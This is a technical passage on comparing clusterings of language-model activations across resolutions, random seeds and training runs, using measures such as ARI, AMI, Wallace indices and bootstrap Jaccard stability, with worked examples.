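In Rumbelow's results, the number of regions at a given percentile depends on the model, the layer and the text, which supports her warning about equal percentiles. At $p=1$, she obtained 20,295 regions on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 5,796 on layer 20 of its instruction-tuned version, which was further trained to follow requests. When she fixed each layer's threshold in advance, chat transcripts occupied 58 regions at layer 4 and 89 at layer 20, while computer code occupied 44 at layer 4 and 42 at layer 20.

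Matching the number of regions does not solve the problem. Rumbelow gave 1,176 harmful and 1,176 benign prompts to the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and built dictionaries from the activation at the last token of each prompt. At the same threshold, $p=12$, and at the layer where each model best separated the two kinds of prompt, the two models' dictionaries were almost the same size but divided the prompts very differently.

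| | Gemma-2-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| All regions | 162 | 161 |
| Regions with only harmful prompts | 37 | 91 |
| Average prompts in each | 31.5 | 12.9 |
| Regions with only benign prompts | 119 | 68 |
| Average prompts in each | 9.6 | 17.2 |

Gemma's dictionary is coarse for harmful prompts and fine for benign ones, and Llama's is the reverse. If a researcher used the same settings for both models and found a cluster of requests about weapons only in Llama, it would be a mistake to conclude that Gemma lacks the category. The cluster might well appear in Gemma at a smaller threshold.

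The same unevenness can occur within a single model. At $K=160$, one category may be split into dozens of clusters while another is still whole, so persisting from $K=100$ to $K=200$ can be a harder test for the first than for the second. It helps to report how many clusters each category's members occupy, and how large those clusters are, alongside each global setting. To compare two models, the researcher can then choose settings that divide the category equally finely, even if the total numbers of clusters differ.

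## Measuring how far two groupings agree

K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily. Cluster 17 at $K=100$ has no connection with cluster 17 at $K=200$, so a researcher can't compare two partitions by counting the activations that kept their label. Measures of agreement are instead based on which activations share a cluster. Most of the popular ones give a lower score when one partition is finer than the other, which is a problem when the researcher changed the resolution on purpose.

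### The contingency table

A *contingency table* has a row for each cluster of one partition and a column for each cluster of the other. The entry $n_{ij}$ is the number of items in both row cluster $i$ and column cluster $j$. Row $i$ sums to $a_i$, the size of row cluster $i$, and column $j$ sums to $b_j$, the size of column cluster $j$.

In this example, three partitions group the same twelve activations, six from animal names and six from place names. Partition $A$ is coarse, with one cluster of six animals and one of six places. Partition $B$ splits each of these into two clusters of three, for example animals into land and sea animals, and places into cities and rivers. Partition $C$ also has four clusters of three, but two contain two animals and one place, and the other two contain one animal and two places.

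| | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | $B_3$ | $B_4$ | $C_1$ | $C_2$ | $C_3$ | $C_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ (animals) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $A_2$ (places) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

$B$ is a refinement of $A$, so each of its columns has a single non-zero cell. $C$ consists entirely of *crossing clusters*, which are fine clusters that draw substantial shares of their members from two or more coarse ones. For testing whether the two categories in $A$ persist at $K=4$, $B$ is the best possible result, and $C$ is the worst possible result with three-member clusters.

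### Counting pairs

$N$ items form $M=N(N-1)/2$ pairs. Warrens and van der Hoef (2019), in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*, build the common pair-based measures from three counts:

$$T=\sum_{i,j}\binom{n_{ij}}{2},\qquad P=\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2},\qquad Q=\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that share a cluster in the first partition, $Q$ the number in the second, and $T$ the number in both. Twelve items form 66 pairs. 30 of these pairs share a cluster in $A$, 12 in $B$, and 12 in $C$. All 12 of $B$'s pairs also share a cluster in $A$, but only 4 of $C$'s do.

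The *Rand index* is the share of pairs that the two partitions treat alike, whether by joining them or by separating them:

$$R=\frac{T+(M-P-Q+T)}{M}.$$

$B$ scores $(12+36)/66=0.73$ and $C$ scores $(4+28)/66=0.48$. Most of this agreement comes from pairs that neither partition joins. Warrens and van der Hoef point out that such pairs usually outnumber the rest, so the Rand index tends to fall between 0.7 and 1 whatever the partitions are like. The index becomes useless with many clusters, since two random and unrelated partitions into 1,000 equal clusters would score about 0.998.

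The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) removes the agreement that chance would produce. Rabbany and Zaïane (2014), in *Generalization of Clustering Agreements and Distances for Overlapping Clusters and Network Communities*, give the general recipe, which works for any measure with a known maximum:

$$\text{adjusted score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{expected score}}{\text{maximum}-\text{expected score}}.$$

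The expected score comes from shuffling the items among the clusters while keeping every cluster's size fixed. A random pair shares a cluster in the first partition with probability $P/M$, so of the $Q$ pairs in the second partition we expect $PQ/M$ to be together in both. Applying the recipe to the Rand index gives

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{T-PQ/M}{\tfrac12(P+Q)-PQ/M}.$$

In the example, $PQ/M=5.45$, so $B$ scores $(12-5.45)/(21-5.45)=0.42$ and $C$ scores $(4-5.45)/(21-5.45)=-0.09$, slightly worse than random. Pairs that both partitions join raise the ARI, and pairs that only one joins lower it. The 18 pairs that $B$ separates only because it is finer therefore lower its score.

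### Entropy and information

The second family of measures asks how well one partition predicts the other. *Entropy* is the uncertainty about which cluster a random item belongs to,

$$H(A)=-\sum_i\frac{a_i}{N}\log_2\frac{a_i}{N},$$

and it comes to 1 bit for $A$, with its two equal clusters, and 2 bits for $B$ and $C$. *Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty that remains about an item's cluster in $A$ once we know its cluster in the other partition:

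$$H(A\mid B)=-\sum_{i,j}\frac{n_{ij}}{N}\log_2\frac{n_{ij}}{b_j}.$$

If an item is in $B_1$, it is an animal, so $H(A\mid B)=0$. If an item is in $C_1$, the odds that it is an animal are 2 to 1, which leaves 0.92 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty.

*Mutual information* is the reduction, $I(A,B)=H(A)-H(A\mid B)$. It is 1 bit for $B$ and 0.08 bits for $C$. *Variation of information* adds up what each partition fails to reveal about the other:

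$$\text{VI}(A,B)=H(A\mid B)+H(B\mid A).$$

$B$ scores $0+1=1$ bit, because knowing that an item is an animal still leaves two possible clusters in $B$. $C$ scores $0.92+1.92=2.84$ bits. Identical partitions score 0. Variation of information is a metric, so the distance from $K=50$ to $K=200$ is never more than the distance from $K=50$ to $K=100$ plus the distance from $K=100$ to $K=200$. But it has no fixed upper limit, and 1 bit means something different for four clusters than for four hundred.

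To get a score that ends at 1, researchers often divide mutual information by the average of the two entropies. This *normalised mutual information* (NMI) is 0.67 for $B$ and 0.05 for $C$. *Adjusted mutual information* (AMI) puts mutual information through the same recipe as ARI:

$$\text{AMI}=\frac{I(A,B)-E[I]}{\tfrac12\big(H(A)+H(B)\big)-E[I]}.$$

If we shuffle the twelve items among the clusters, a cluster of three is all animals or all places with probability 2/11, and otherwise it splits 2 to 1. The expected conditional entropy is $\tfrac{9}{11}\times0.92=0.75$ bits, so $E[I]=0.25$. After adjusting for chance, $B$ scores 0.60 and $C$ scores −0.13. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, show that adjusting the variation of information gives the same scores. Its expected value here is 2.50 bits, so the score for $B$ is $1-1/2.50=0.60$.

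### Chance agreement between fine partitions

Chance produces more mutual information as clusters get smaller. Suppose a researcher twice divided 210,000 tokens at random into 1,000 equal clusters, the scale of the BERT study by Dalvi and colleagues. An average cell of the contingency table would hold only 0.21 tokens. Almost every token would therefore be in a nearly empty cell, so its cluster in one partition would seem to predict its cluster in the other. NMI would be about 0.25 even though the partitions are unrelated.

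Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, point out that in the extreme case where every item gets its own cluster, the partition is worthless, yet it has the highest possible mutual information with any other partition. They also tested community-finding methods on artificial networks with known groups. With its resolution parameter set to 10, one method found far too many groups in networks with a few large ones, but it still ranked highly by NMI. In networks with so little group structure that most measures gave negative scores, the NMI scores still indicated that the same setting had found communities.

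The bias also affects a search for the best match. Romano and colleagues generated random partitions of 100 items into 2 to 10 clusters and used NMI to pick the one closest to a fixed partition with four. The partitions picked tended to have ten clusters, even though all the candidates were random. AMI reduced this bias, and ARI nearly removed it. Romano and colleagues note that the problem shrinks when there are many items per cell of the table. Activation studies can't rely on this, since comparing 200,000 activations grouped into 200 clusters with the same activations grouped into 400 leaves an average of 2.5 per cell.

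Jerdee and colleagues also object to AMI, because of its baseline. The baseline comes from shuffling the items, which mostly produces nearly even contingency tables, whereas real comparisons tend to produce very uneven ones. They prefer a *reduced* mutual information, which subtracts the information needed to transmit the contingency table itself. In their tests the two measures gave fairly similar results, though AMI indicated somewhat more structure where the groups were weakest. The objection seems sound in principle, but using NMI with no correction is a bigger problem.

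All these corrections only test whether two groupings agree more than they would if the labels were shuffled. Two clusterings of the same points would also pass this test if the points had no cluster structure. Ruling out that possibility requires null models built from data or untrained networks.

### The penalty for refinement

$B$ keeps every pair of its own members together in $A$ and still gets an ARI of 0.42. The shortfall is not a quirk of small numbers. If each of many equal clusters splits cleanly into $m$ equal parts, then $T=Q$, $P$ is about $m$ times $Q$, and the chance term is small, so

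$$\text{ARI}\approx\frac{Q}{\tfrac12(mQ+Q)}=\frac{2}{m+1}.$$

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) between 100 clusters and 200 clusters perfectly nested within them is about 0.67, and with 400 nested clusters it falls to about 0.40. A low ARI between two resolutions is therefore not evidence of instability by itself.

The size of the penalty depends on the measure. For the same perfect split of 100 clusters into 200, the mutual information is $\log_2 100=6.64$ bits and the average entropy of the two partitions is 7.14 bits, so AMI is about 0.93 if there are many items per cell. With a stability threshold of 0.8, this pair would count as stable by AMI but not by ARI.

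Lazarenko and Bonald (2021) show in *Pairwise Adjusted Mutual Information* how the penalty varies with resolution. They divided 100 items into ten consecutive blocks of ten and compared this with blocks of every other size. AMI was highest at blocks of ten, where the two groupings are identical, and had smaller peaks at 20, 30 and so on up to 90, where the blocks of ten fit inside the larger ones. AMI therefore responds to nesting, but a researcher can't tell from a single value whether two partitions nest but differ greatly in fineness, or don't nest but differ only slightly in fineness.

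### One-sided measures

The remedy is to ask about each direction separately. Jerdee and colleagues compare it to labelling people by town and by country, where the town tells you the country but the country does not tell you the town. The two *Wallace indices* do this with pairs:

$$W_{\text{fine}\to\text{coarse}}=\frac{T}{Q},\qquad W_{\text{coarse}\to\text{fine}}=\frac{T}{P}.$$

The first index is the probability that two items from the same fine cluster also share a coarse cluster. It is $12/12=1.0$ for $B$ and $4/12=0.33$ for $C$. The second is the probability that two items from the same coarse cluster also share a fine cluster, which is only 0.40 for $B$ because $B$ splits the coarse clusters. *Comparing Two Partitions of Non-Equal Sets of Units* (2018) gives the general rule that splitting clusters lowers one index without changing the other, and merging them does the reverse.

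Microbiologists use the Wallace coefficient to compare ways of typing bacteria, and *A Confidence Interval for the Wallace Coefficient of Concordance* gives an error range for it. In *Multiple-Locus Variable Number Tandem Repeat Analysis for Streptococcus pneumoniae*, two bacterial samples with the same type under a fine method had an 87.4% chance of sharing a type under a coarser one. Two samples with the same type under the coarser method had a 43.3% chance of sharing a type under the fine one. A symmetric measure would have combined these into one intermediate figure, which would not show that the fine types nest fairly well within the coarser ones.

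A raw Wallace index still needs a correction for chance. In the fine-to-coarse direction, shuffled items would score $P/M$, which is 0.45 in the example, so $C$'s 0.33 is below chance and not a third of the way to perfect. Putting the index through the usual recipe gives

$$AW_{\text{fine}\to\text{coarse}}=\frac{T/Q-P/M}{1-P/M},$$

or 1.0 for $B$ and −0.22 for $C$. The chance level $P/M$ depends only on the coarse partition. This is convenient when a researcher compares one coarse partition with several finer ones, because the baseline stays where it is.

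Warrens and van der Hoef show that ARI is the harmonic mean of the two corrected indices, an average that leans towards the smaller number. For $B$ the two indices are 1.0 and 0.27, so ARI is 0.42.

Conditional entropy gives the same kind of answer in bits. $H(A\mid B)$ is 0 for a perfect refinement however many pieces there are, while $H(B\mid A)$ measures how far the fine partition splits the coarse one. The correction matters even more here, because small clusters come out pure by luck. Random triples of our twelve items leave 0.75 bits of uncertainty about the category, and random pairs leave only 0.55. A corrected score is

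$$1-\frac{H(A\mid B)}{E[H(A\mid B)]},$$

which is 1.0 for $B$ and −0.22 for $C$. It matches the corrected Wallace index exactly in this example because a cluster of three is either pure or split 2 to 1, and in general the two differ. AMI turns into this score when the smaller of the two entropies replaces their average as the maximum, provided the coarse partition has the smaller entropy.

Leaving out the correction can bias a one-sided measure more than a symmetric one. When Jerdee and colleagues divided uncorrected mutual information by the entropy of the true groups alone, the resulting measure favoured the method that found too many communities even more than NMI did. NMI's denominator grows with the number of clusters, which offsets part of the bias.

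A fine-to-coarse score is 1.0 whether animals split into two groups or twenty, and also whenever the coarse partition puts everything into one cluster. In the second case, $P=M$ and the corrected index is undefined. The index is also undefined if every fine cluster has a single member, because there are then no pairs to check. It makes sense to report the number and sizes of the clusters with the score, and to give the coarse-to-fine score too.

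The standard formulas also assume that both partitions cover the same items. HDBSCAN breaks this assumption because the points it labels as noise can change across resolutions. Comparing only the items in both partitions leaves out the points whose status changed. *Comparing Two Partitions of Non-Equal Sets of Units* proposes modified Wallace indices for cases where items join or leave between partitions, which may suit HDBSCAN better.

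### Uneven clusters

Large clusters dominate any measure that counts pairs of items. A cluster of 200 has 12.5 times as many items as a cluster of 16, but about 166 times as many pairs (19,900 compared with 120). Warrens and van der Hoef illustrate this with 1,056 items in 4 clusters of 200 and 16 clusters of 16. In one comparison, the large clusters match perfectly and the small ones are thoroughly mixed with one another. In the other, the small clusters match and the large ones are mixed.

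| | ARI | AMI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 large clusters match, 16 small ones are mixed | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| 16 small clusters match, 4 large ones are mixed | 0.14 | 0.51 |

The ARI is 0.97, close to its maximum of 1, even though 16 of the 20 clusters have broken up. ARI is therefore the wrong measure to report if the small clusters are the rare concepts that a researcher wants to monitor. AMI reflects the breakup better, but uneven cluster sizes also affect it, and less predictably.

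Romano and colleagues explain the difference between ARI and AMI with a single formula that contains both. The formula equals ARI when its parameter $q$ is 2 and approaches AMI as $q$ approaches 1. Lower values of $q$ give more credit to pure clusters. In their example, the reference has three clusters of 50 items. One candidate matches the first cluster exactly but misplaces 12 items, 6 in each direction between the other two. The other candidate misplaces 10 items, spread over all three clusters. AMI is higher for the candidate with the pure cluster, at about 0.77 to 0.74, while ARI is higher for the one with fewer mistakes, at 0.81 to 0.79.

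"Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures" (Romano et al., 2016) recommends the adjusted Rand index (ARI) when the reference partition has large clusters of equal size, and adjusted mutual information (AMI) when it is uneven and has small ones. This advice is for comparisons against a known correct partition. A test across resolutions has none, but the same reasoning applies if the coarse partition serves as the reference. Clusters of activations usually vary a lot in size, so AMI is often the better overall score.

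AMI takes longer to compute because the time needed for its chance term grows with the number of items. The extra time accumulates when a researcher compares dozens of partitions with one another. Lazarenko and Bonald propose a faster version that averages over swaps of two labels instead of full shuffles, so its computing time depends only on the size of the contingency table. They used both versions to rank ten clusterings of each of 79 datasets, and the two rankings had a correlation above 0.95 for 65 of the datasets.

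It is often more informative to break the overall score apart. For each row cluster, Warrens and van der Hoef compute the share of its pairs that are still together in the other partition,

$$w_i=\frac{\sum_j\binom{n_{ij}}{2}}{\binom{a_i}{2}},$$

and the coarse-to-fine Wallace index is the average of these with the number of pairs as weights. Swapping rows and columns gives a score for each fine cluster. They grouped 336 proteins from *E. coli* bacteria by K-means with $K=4$ and compared the result with eight known classes. The ARI was 0.73. The eight classes are the finer grouping here, so the weighted average of their scores is the fine-to-coarse Wallace index. Two of the classes had 86% of the weight in it, and two classes of two proteins each scored 0 without any visible effect on the total. A plain average of the scores would give every class an equal say, at the price of letting a class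 of two proteins count as much as one of 143.

ARI and AMI ignore where the items lie. Reassigning an activation from the edge of one cluster to the neighbouring cluster changes the score as much as reassigning one from the centre to a cluster on the far side of the space. For graphs, Rabbany and Zaïane construct two partitions with identical contingency tables against the true one, although one of them follows the graph's connections much better. The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about resolution. *Comparing Graph Clusterings* (2018) compared a coarse and a fine level of the same hierarchy with the true partition. The fine level was closer according to ARI, but the result reversed with a version of ARI that takes the graph's edges into account. With activations, a simple precaution is to repeat the comparison without the points that lie almost as close to a second centroid as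 to their own.

### Matching individual clusters

To find out what happened to the animals cluster in particular, the researcher has to compare sets. The *Jaccard overlap* of clusters $S$ and $S'$ is

$$J(S,S')=\frac{|S\cap S'|}{|S\cup S'|}.$$

The overlap between animals and land animals in the example is $3/6=0.5$, and the overlap between animals and the mixed cluster $C_1$ is $2/7=0.29$. Because the denominator is the union, the overlap is high only when the same cluster returns at about the same size, so a clean split lowers it, just as it lowers ARI. Dividing by the size of the fine cluster instead gives its *containment*, which is $3/3=1.0$ for land animals and $2/3=0.67$ for $C_1$. Containment is more useful for tracking a cluster through many resolutions.

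The name is ambiguous because a second Jaccard index compares whole partitions. *Comparing partitions through the Matching Error* (Bourel, Ghattas and González, 2019) defines it over pairs as $T/(P+Q-T)$, in the notation above. This index is 0.40 for $B$ and 0.11 for $C$, so a paper that reports "Jaccard similarity" needs to specify which index it uses.

If both partitions have the same number of clusters, the clusters can be paired one to one. When each cluster chooses its best partner independently, several may choose the same one and leave others unpaired. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest total overlap. Gagolewski (2024), in *Normalised Clustering Accuracy*, notes that its running time grows with the cube of the number of clusters, which is manageable for a few hundred. Bourel and colleagues study the *matching error*, the share of items that fall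 outside the overlaps between paired clusters.

One-to-one pairing works poorly when the numbers of clusters differ. The definition that Bourel and colleagues use still applies, since each cluster in the smaller partition gets a different partner in the larger one, but every item in the leftover clusters counts as an error. In the example, animals can pair with land animals and places with cities, leaving out sea animals and rivers. $B$ therefore has an error of 0.5 despite being a perfect refinement, and $C$ has 0.67. If 100 equal clusters split evenly into 200, half of the items count as errors.

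When comparing groupings at different resolutions, it is better to allow several fine clusters to be matched to the same coarse one. *Purity* is the share of items that are in the coarse cluster matched to their fine cluster. It is 1.0 for $B$ and 0.67 for $C$. A purity of 0.67 is the lowest possible for clusters of three items drawn from two categories, and random clusters would average 0.73.

To avoid such misleading minimum values, Gagolewski proposes a score that matches clusters one to one and equals 0 when every cluster's members are spread evenly over the other partition. Its main definition assumes that both partitions have the same number of clusters. Gagolewski deliberately does not correct the score for chance, because a score that can't go below 0 can't average 0 on random partitions. A fixed minimum is helpful for ranking algorithms over many datasets, but in a stability test,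 a score that averages 0 on random partitions shows more directly whether the agreement exceeds chance.

### Overlapping and hierarchical groupings

If we treat the inputs on which an SAE latent fires as its cluster, each input belongs to many clusters at once. The contingency table no longer works as before, because an input can appear in several cells and the totals exceed $N$.

The *omega index*, which Collins and Dent proposed in 1988, extends ARI to this case. For each pair of items, it counts how many clusters they share in each grouping, and the groupings agree on the pair if the counts are equal. If $s$ is the share of pairs on which they agree and $e$ is the share expected by chance, the index is

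$$\omega=\frac{s-e}{1-e}.$$

In a partition, a pair can share only zero clusters or one, so $s$ is the Rand index and $\omega$ is the ARI. Requiring equal counts is strict for SAEs, because two tokens that share seven latents in a small dictionary and eight in a larger one count as a disagreement, just like two tokens that share seven in the small one and none in the larger. Feature splitting changes these counts even when the larger dictionary only refines the smaller one.

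Gates, Wood and colleagues (2017), in *On comparing clusterings*, compare items instead of pairs or clusters. Their *element-centric similarity* imagines a random walk that starts at one item, steps to another item in one of the same clusters, and jumps back to the start from time to time. Items that share more clusters with the starting item, or smaller ones, get more visits. The score for an item measures how similar its visits are under the two groupings, and the overall score is the average. For partitions, the formula reduces to

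$$S_i=\frac{|A(i)\cap B(i)|}{\max\big(|A(i)|,|B(i)|\big)},$$

where $A(i)$ and $B(i)$ are the clusters that contain item $i$. Every item scores $3/6=0.5$ under $B$. Under $C$, eight items score $2/6$ and four score $1/6$, for an average of 0.28. The measure is symmetric, so it penalises refinement too.

The main advantage of this measure is that it scores each item separately. Gates and colleagues ran K-means 100 times on handwritten digits and compared the runs with the true labels and with one another. K-means grouped zeros correctly and consistently. Threes and eights moved between groups from run to run, while ones and nines were confused in the same way each time. A single overall score would not have distinguished the unstable digits from the consistently wrong ones.

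For trees, the same measure weights each cluster by $e^{r\ell}$, where $\ell$ runs from 0 at the top of the tree to 1 at the bottom. A low $r$ emphasises coarse levels and a high $r$ emphasises fine ones. A researcher can therefore compare a whole tree with a flat partition and see which levels the partition resembles. Gates and colleagues also suggest an extension to memberships of varying strength, which would suit SAE latents because a latent can fire weakly or strongly.

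They argue that theirs is the only common measure without serious biases, but one of their tests is open to question. They shuffle the members of 32 equal clusters and treat it as a flaw if a measure's score falls to 0, because the number and sizes of the clusters have not changed. But a measure corrected for chance is designed to score 0 in that case. Element-centric similarity is not corrected for chance, so a researcher who wants to interpret a score has to work out the chance level separately. In the twelve-item example, random clusters of three would average 0.32, so $C$'s 0.28 is below chance.

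### Choosing a measure

Higher scores mean closer agreement, except for variation of information, where lower scores do. The scores compare $B$ and $C$ with the coarse partition $A$, except in the rows for single clusters, which compare $B_1$ and $C_1$ with the animals cluster.

| Question | Measure | $B$ | $C$ | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two partitions of similar fineness nearly the same? | ARI | 0.42 | −0.09 | Large clusters dominate |
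| Are they nearly the same, with small clusters counting for more? | AMI | 0.60 | −0.13 | Still penalises refinement |
| How far apart are they, in bits? | Variation of information | 1.00 | 2.84 | No correction for chance |
| Do the fine clusters lie inside the coarse ones? | Fine-to-coarse Wallace index, corrected | 1.00 | −0.22 | Ignores the number of pieces |
| How much does the fine partition reveal about the coarse one? | Conditional entropy, corrected | 1.00 | −0.22 | Needs the correction most when clusters are small |
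| Do the coarse clusters stay in one piece? | Coarse-to-fine Wallace index, corrected | 0.27 | −0.06 | Falls with every split |
| Has one cluster returned at about the same size? | Jaccard overlap | 0.50 | 0.29 | Low for a clean split |
| Did one fine cluster come from a single coarse one? | Containment | 1.00 | 0.67 | Small clusters can score well by luck |
| Which cluster corresponds to which? | Hungarian matching (share of items matched) | 0.50 | 0.33 | Needs equal numbers of clusters |
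| Which items changed company? | Element-centric similarity | 0.50 | 0.28 | Chance level is above 0 |
| Do two overlapping groupings agree? | Omega index | 0.42 | −0.09 | Requires exactly equal counts |

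## Testing whether a cluster recurs at one resolution

When a cluster of animal names appears at $K=100$, the check that takes the least compute is to run the method at $K=100$ again and see whether the cluster reappears. Both runs have the same number of clusters, so the penalty for refinement mostly disappears, and ARI, Jaccard overlap and one-to-one matching all work well.

### Changing one thing at a time

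The researcher fixes the layer, the preparation and the resolution, then repeats the clustering with a single change. If the random seed and the text sample changed together, the researcher could not tell which one broke up a cluster.

| Change | What stays fixed | What a missing cluster suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm seed | Network, activations, settings | The method can settle on several different partitions |
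| Data sample | Network, settings | The cluster depends on the particular texts |
| Data order | Network, activations, settings | The partition depends on which activations arrive first |
| Training run | Design of the network, inputs, settings | Another network of the same design groups the inputs differently |

Changing the random seed is a useful test only if the clustering method uses one. Ward linkage gives the same tree every time on the same data, so perfect recurrence over repeated Ward runs is not evidence that a cluster is stable. Data order matters mainly for methods that process data as a stream, such as Rumbelow's.

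Two samples of text contain different tokens, but the agreement measures need a common set of items. One solution is to keep some texts out of both samples and assign their activations to the nearest centroid from each run. Sampling whole texts is safer than sampling single tokens, because tokens from one article share a context, and splitting an article between the samples would make them more alike than two independent samples.

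Retraining the network, unlike the other changes, tests whether a cluster recurs in a different network. A cluster that disappears after retraining may still describe a real category in the first network, since the two networks may have different categories. If it disappears when only the algorithm's seed changes, that counts against it as a description of the network. Centroids from two networks can't be compared directly, because dimension 12 of one has no relation to dimension 12 of the other, so the researcher has to give both networks the same inputs and compare the members of the clusters. Training an SAE twice on the same network's activations changes only the algorithm's seed.

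Each cluster needs its own score as well as the partition, because a high ARI can hide the loss of several small clusters.

### Scores from repeated samples

*Consensus clustering*, which Monti and colleagues introduced in 2003 for gene data, scores pairs of items. The researcher clusters many random subsamples at the same $K$ and computes, for every two items $i$ and $j$,

$$M_{ij}=\frac{\text{runs in which } i \text{ and } j \text{ share a cluster}}{\text{runs in which the sample contains both}}.$$

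With 50 subsamples of 80% each, any two activations appear together in about 32. If *otter* and *seal* share a cluster in 30 of those, their consensus is 0.94. If *otter* and *Thames* share one in 12, their consensus is 0.38, and the boundary between them is uncertain. A stable partition gives values near 0 or 1, and a cluster's score is the average over all its pairs. The consensus table has an entry for every pair of items, so it has the same memory problem as Ward linkage. For activations, computing it is practical for a few thousand items.

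*Prediction strength*, from Tibshirani and Walther (2005), splits the data into a training half and a test half and clusters each into $K$ groups. It then assigns the test items to the nearest training centroid and checks which pairs from each test cluster $T_j$ are still together:

$$\text{ps}(K)=\min_j\frac{\text{pairs in } T_j \text{ with the same training centroid}}{\text{all pairs in } T_j}.$$

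If a test cluster has ten members and the training centroids put eight in one cluster and two in another, 29 of its 45 pairs stay together, for a score of 0.64. The usual rule is to pick the largest $K$ with a prediction strength of at least 0.8 or 0.9. Taking the minimum score across clusters is reasonable for five clusters but too strict for 500, where at least one will nearly always split. For activations, the individual cluster scores are more useful than their minimum.

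Hennig's bootstrap score (2007) was designed for single clusters. A bootstrap sample draws $N$ items from the $N$ available, with replacement, so it contains about 63% of the distinct items. For a cluster $S$ and $B$ such samples, the score is

$$\bar J(S)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\max_{S'}J(S_b,S'),$$

where $S_b$ is the part of $S$ that the sample contains and $S'$ ranges over the clusters found in that sample. Hennig's usual cut-offs treat an average of 0.75 or more as stable and 0.85 or more as highly stable. Between 0.6 and 0.75, the cluster may indicate a real pattern, but its exact membership is doubtful. Below 0.6, it should not be trusted. For example, if 80 of a cluster's 100 members come back together with 10 outsiders, the overlap is $80/110=0.73$, just short of stable.

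These cut-offs are rules of thumb with no correction for chance, which matters most for very large clusters. Two random sets that each contain 90% of the items have a Jaccard overlap of about $0.81/0.99=0.82$, so a very large cluster can pass even if it reflects no real structure. Sampling with replacement can also cause problems for density-based methods such as HDBSCAN, because copies of one activation look like a dense region. Subsampling without replacement avoids this.

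Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, ran a large comparison of this kind on ordinary tabular data, with 100 repeats for each method. K-means with spread-out starting points was among the most consistent methods across random splits of the data, and single linkage was the least consistent. Cutting a single-linkage tree into $K$ clusters often separates only a few stray points from the rest, and these points differ between samples even though the tree may barely change.

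Gan and colleagues also found that clusters can be stable without being correct. When they reduced a breast cancer dataset to fewer dimensions and clustered it, the clusters were moderately stable but did not agree with the known classes under any method.

### Exemplar Partitioning with shuffled text

Rumbelow measured how much the regions in Exemplar Partitioning depend on the order of the text by building dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with the text in five different orders at each of three thresholds. The five builds at each threshold used the same centre. She paired the regions of every two builds with the Hungarian algorithm, using the cosine between region means, and defined a region's stability as its average cosine with its partners in the other four builds. Builds differ slightly in size, so some regions have no match. She left these out of the averages, which probably inflates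 the results slightly.

She also tried to predict a region's stability from a single build. Her predictor combines the number of members $n$ with their *coherence* $c$, the length of the average of their unit vectors. Coherence is 1 if all the members point the same way and falls as they spread out.

Rumbelow's argument for the formula is informal, but a short calculation leads to nearly the same place. The members have length 1 and their average has length $c$, so their mean squared distance from that average is $1-c^2$. If they were independent draws, averaging $n$ of them would leave a squared error of about $(1-c^2)/n$. What matters for the direction is this error relative to the squared length of the average:

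$$\text{squared error in direction}\approx\frac{1-c^2}{n\,c^2}.$$

The predictor is the logarithm of the denominator,

$$D=\log_{10}(n\,c^2).$$

For example, take a loose region of 1,000 members with coherence 0.4 and a tight region of 10 members with coherence 0.9.

| | Loose region | Tight region |
|---|---|---|
| $n\,c^2$ | $1000\times0.16=160$ | $10\times0.81=8.1$ |
| $D$ | 2.20 | 0.91 |
| Squared error in direction | 0.005 | 0.023 |

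The loose region should be more stable, because it has enough members to offset their disagreement. The difference in $D$ suggests that its mean is about 20 times as precise, but the full formula gives a factor of 4.5. $D$ underrates tight regions because it leaves out the numerator.

Rumbelow ranked the regions by $D$ and divided them into fifths. The table gives the average matched cosine in three of the fifths and the Spearman correlation between $D$ and stability. A Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

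| Percentile $p$ | Average number of regions | Lowest fifth | Middle fifth | Highest fifth | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 303 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1,237 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 4,934 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Member count is the strongest predictor of stability. Its logarithm alone has a correlation of 0.62 to 0.65 with stability, compared with 0.30 to 0.43 for coherence alone. The exemplar's closeness to the region mean has a weak negative correlation with stability. Rumbelow attributes this to evenly filled parts of the space, where any exemplar represents its region well but the boundaries around it are arbitrary.

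With sampling noise alone, the two regions in the example should recur with cosines of about 0.99 and 0.98, so noise can't account for cosines this low in regions like them. Rumbelow attributes the remaining shortfall to boundaries that move because a new exemplar gives the region a slightly different territory. She therefore recommends using $D$ to rank regions, but not to estimate how closely one will recur.

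She advises setting the low-ranked regions aside before interpreting them. This avoids building a second dictionary, but it would remove rare concepts first because $D$ depends heavily on the number of members. A researcher who wants to monitor a rare concept would do better to shuffle the stream, rebuild the dictionary and look for the concept's region. Comparing members would also help, because two regions can have similar means without containing the same activations.

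### Training the network again

Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, tested whether clusters recur across training runs of image networks. On one dataset, the networks learned 13 coarse classes, such as birds and furniture, without labels for the four subclasses in each. After training, the researchers clustered the activations within each coarse class and compared the clusters with the subclasses.

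Three training runs of the same network had very similar AMI with the true subclasses at each layer. But ARI between the runs was low at most layers, so the clusters grouped the images differently from run to run. All the runs used the same images, and Ward linkage has no random seed, so these differences came from training.

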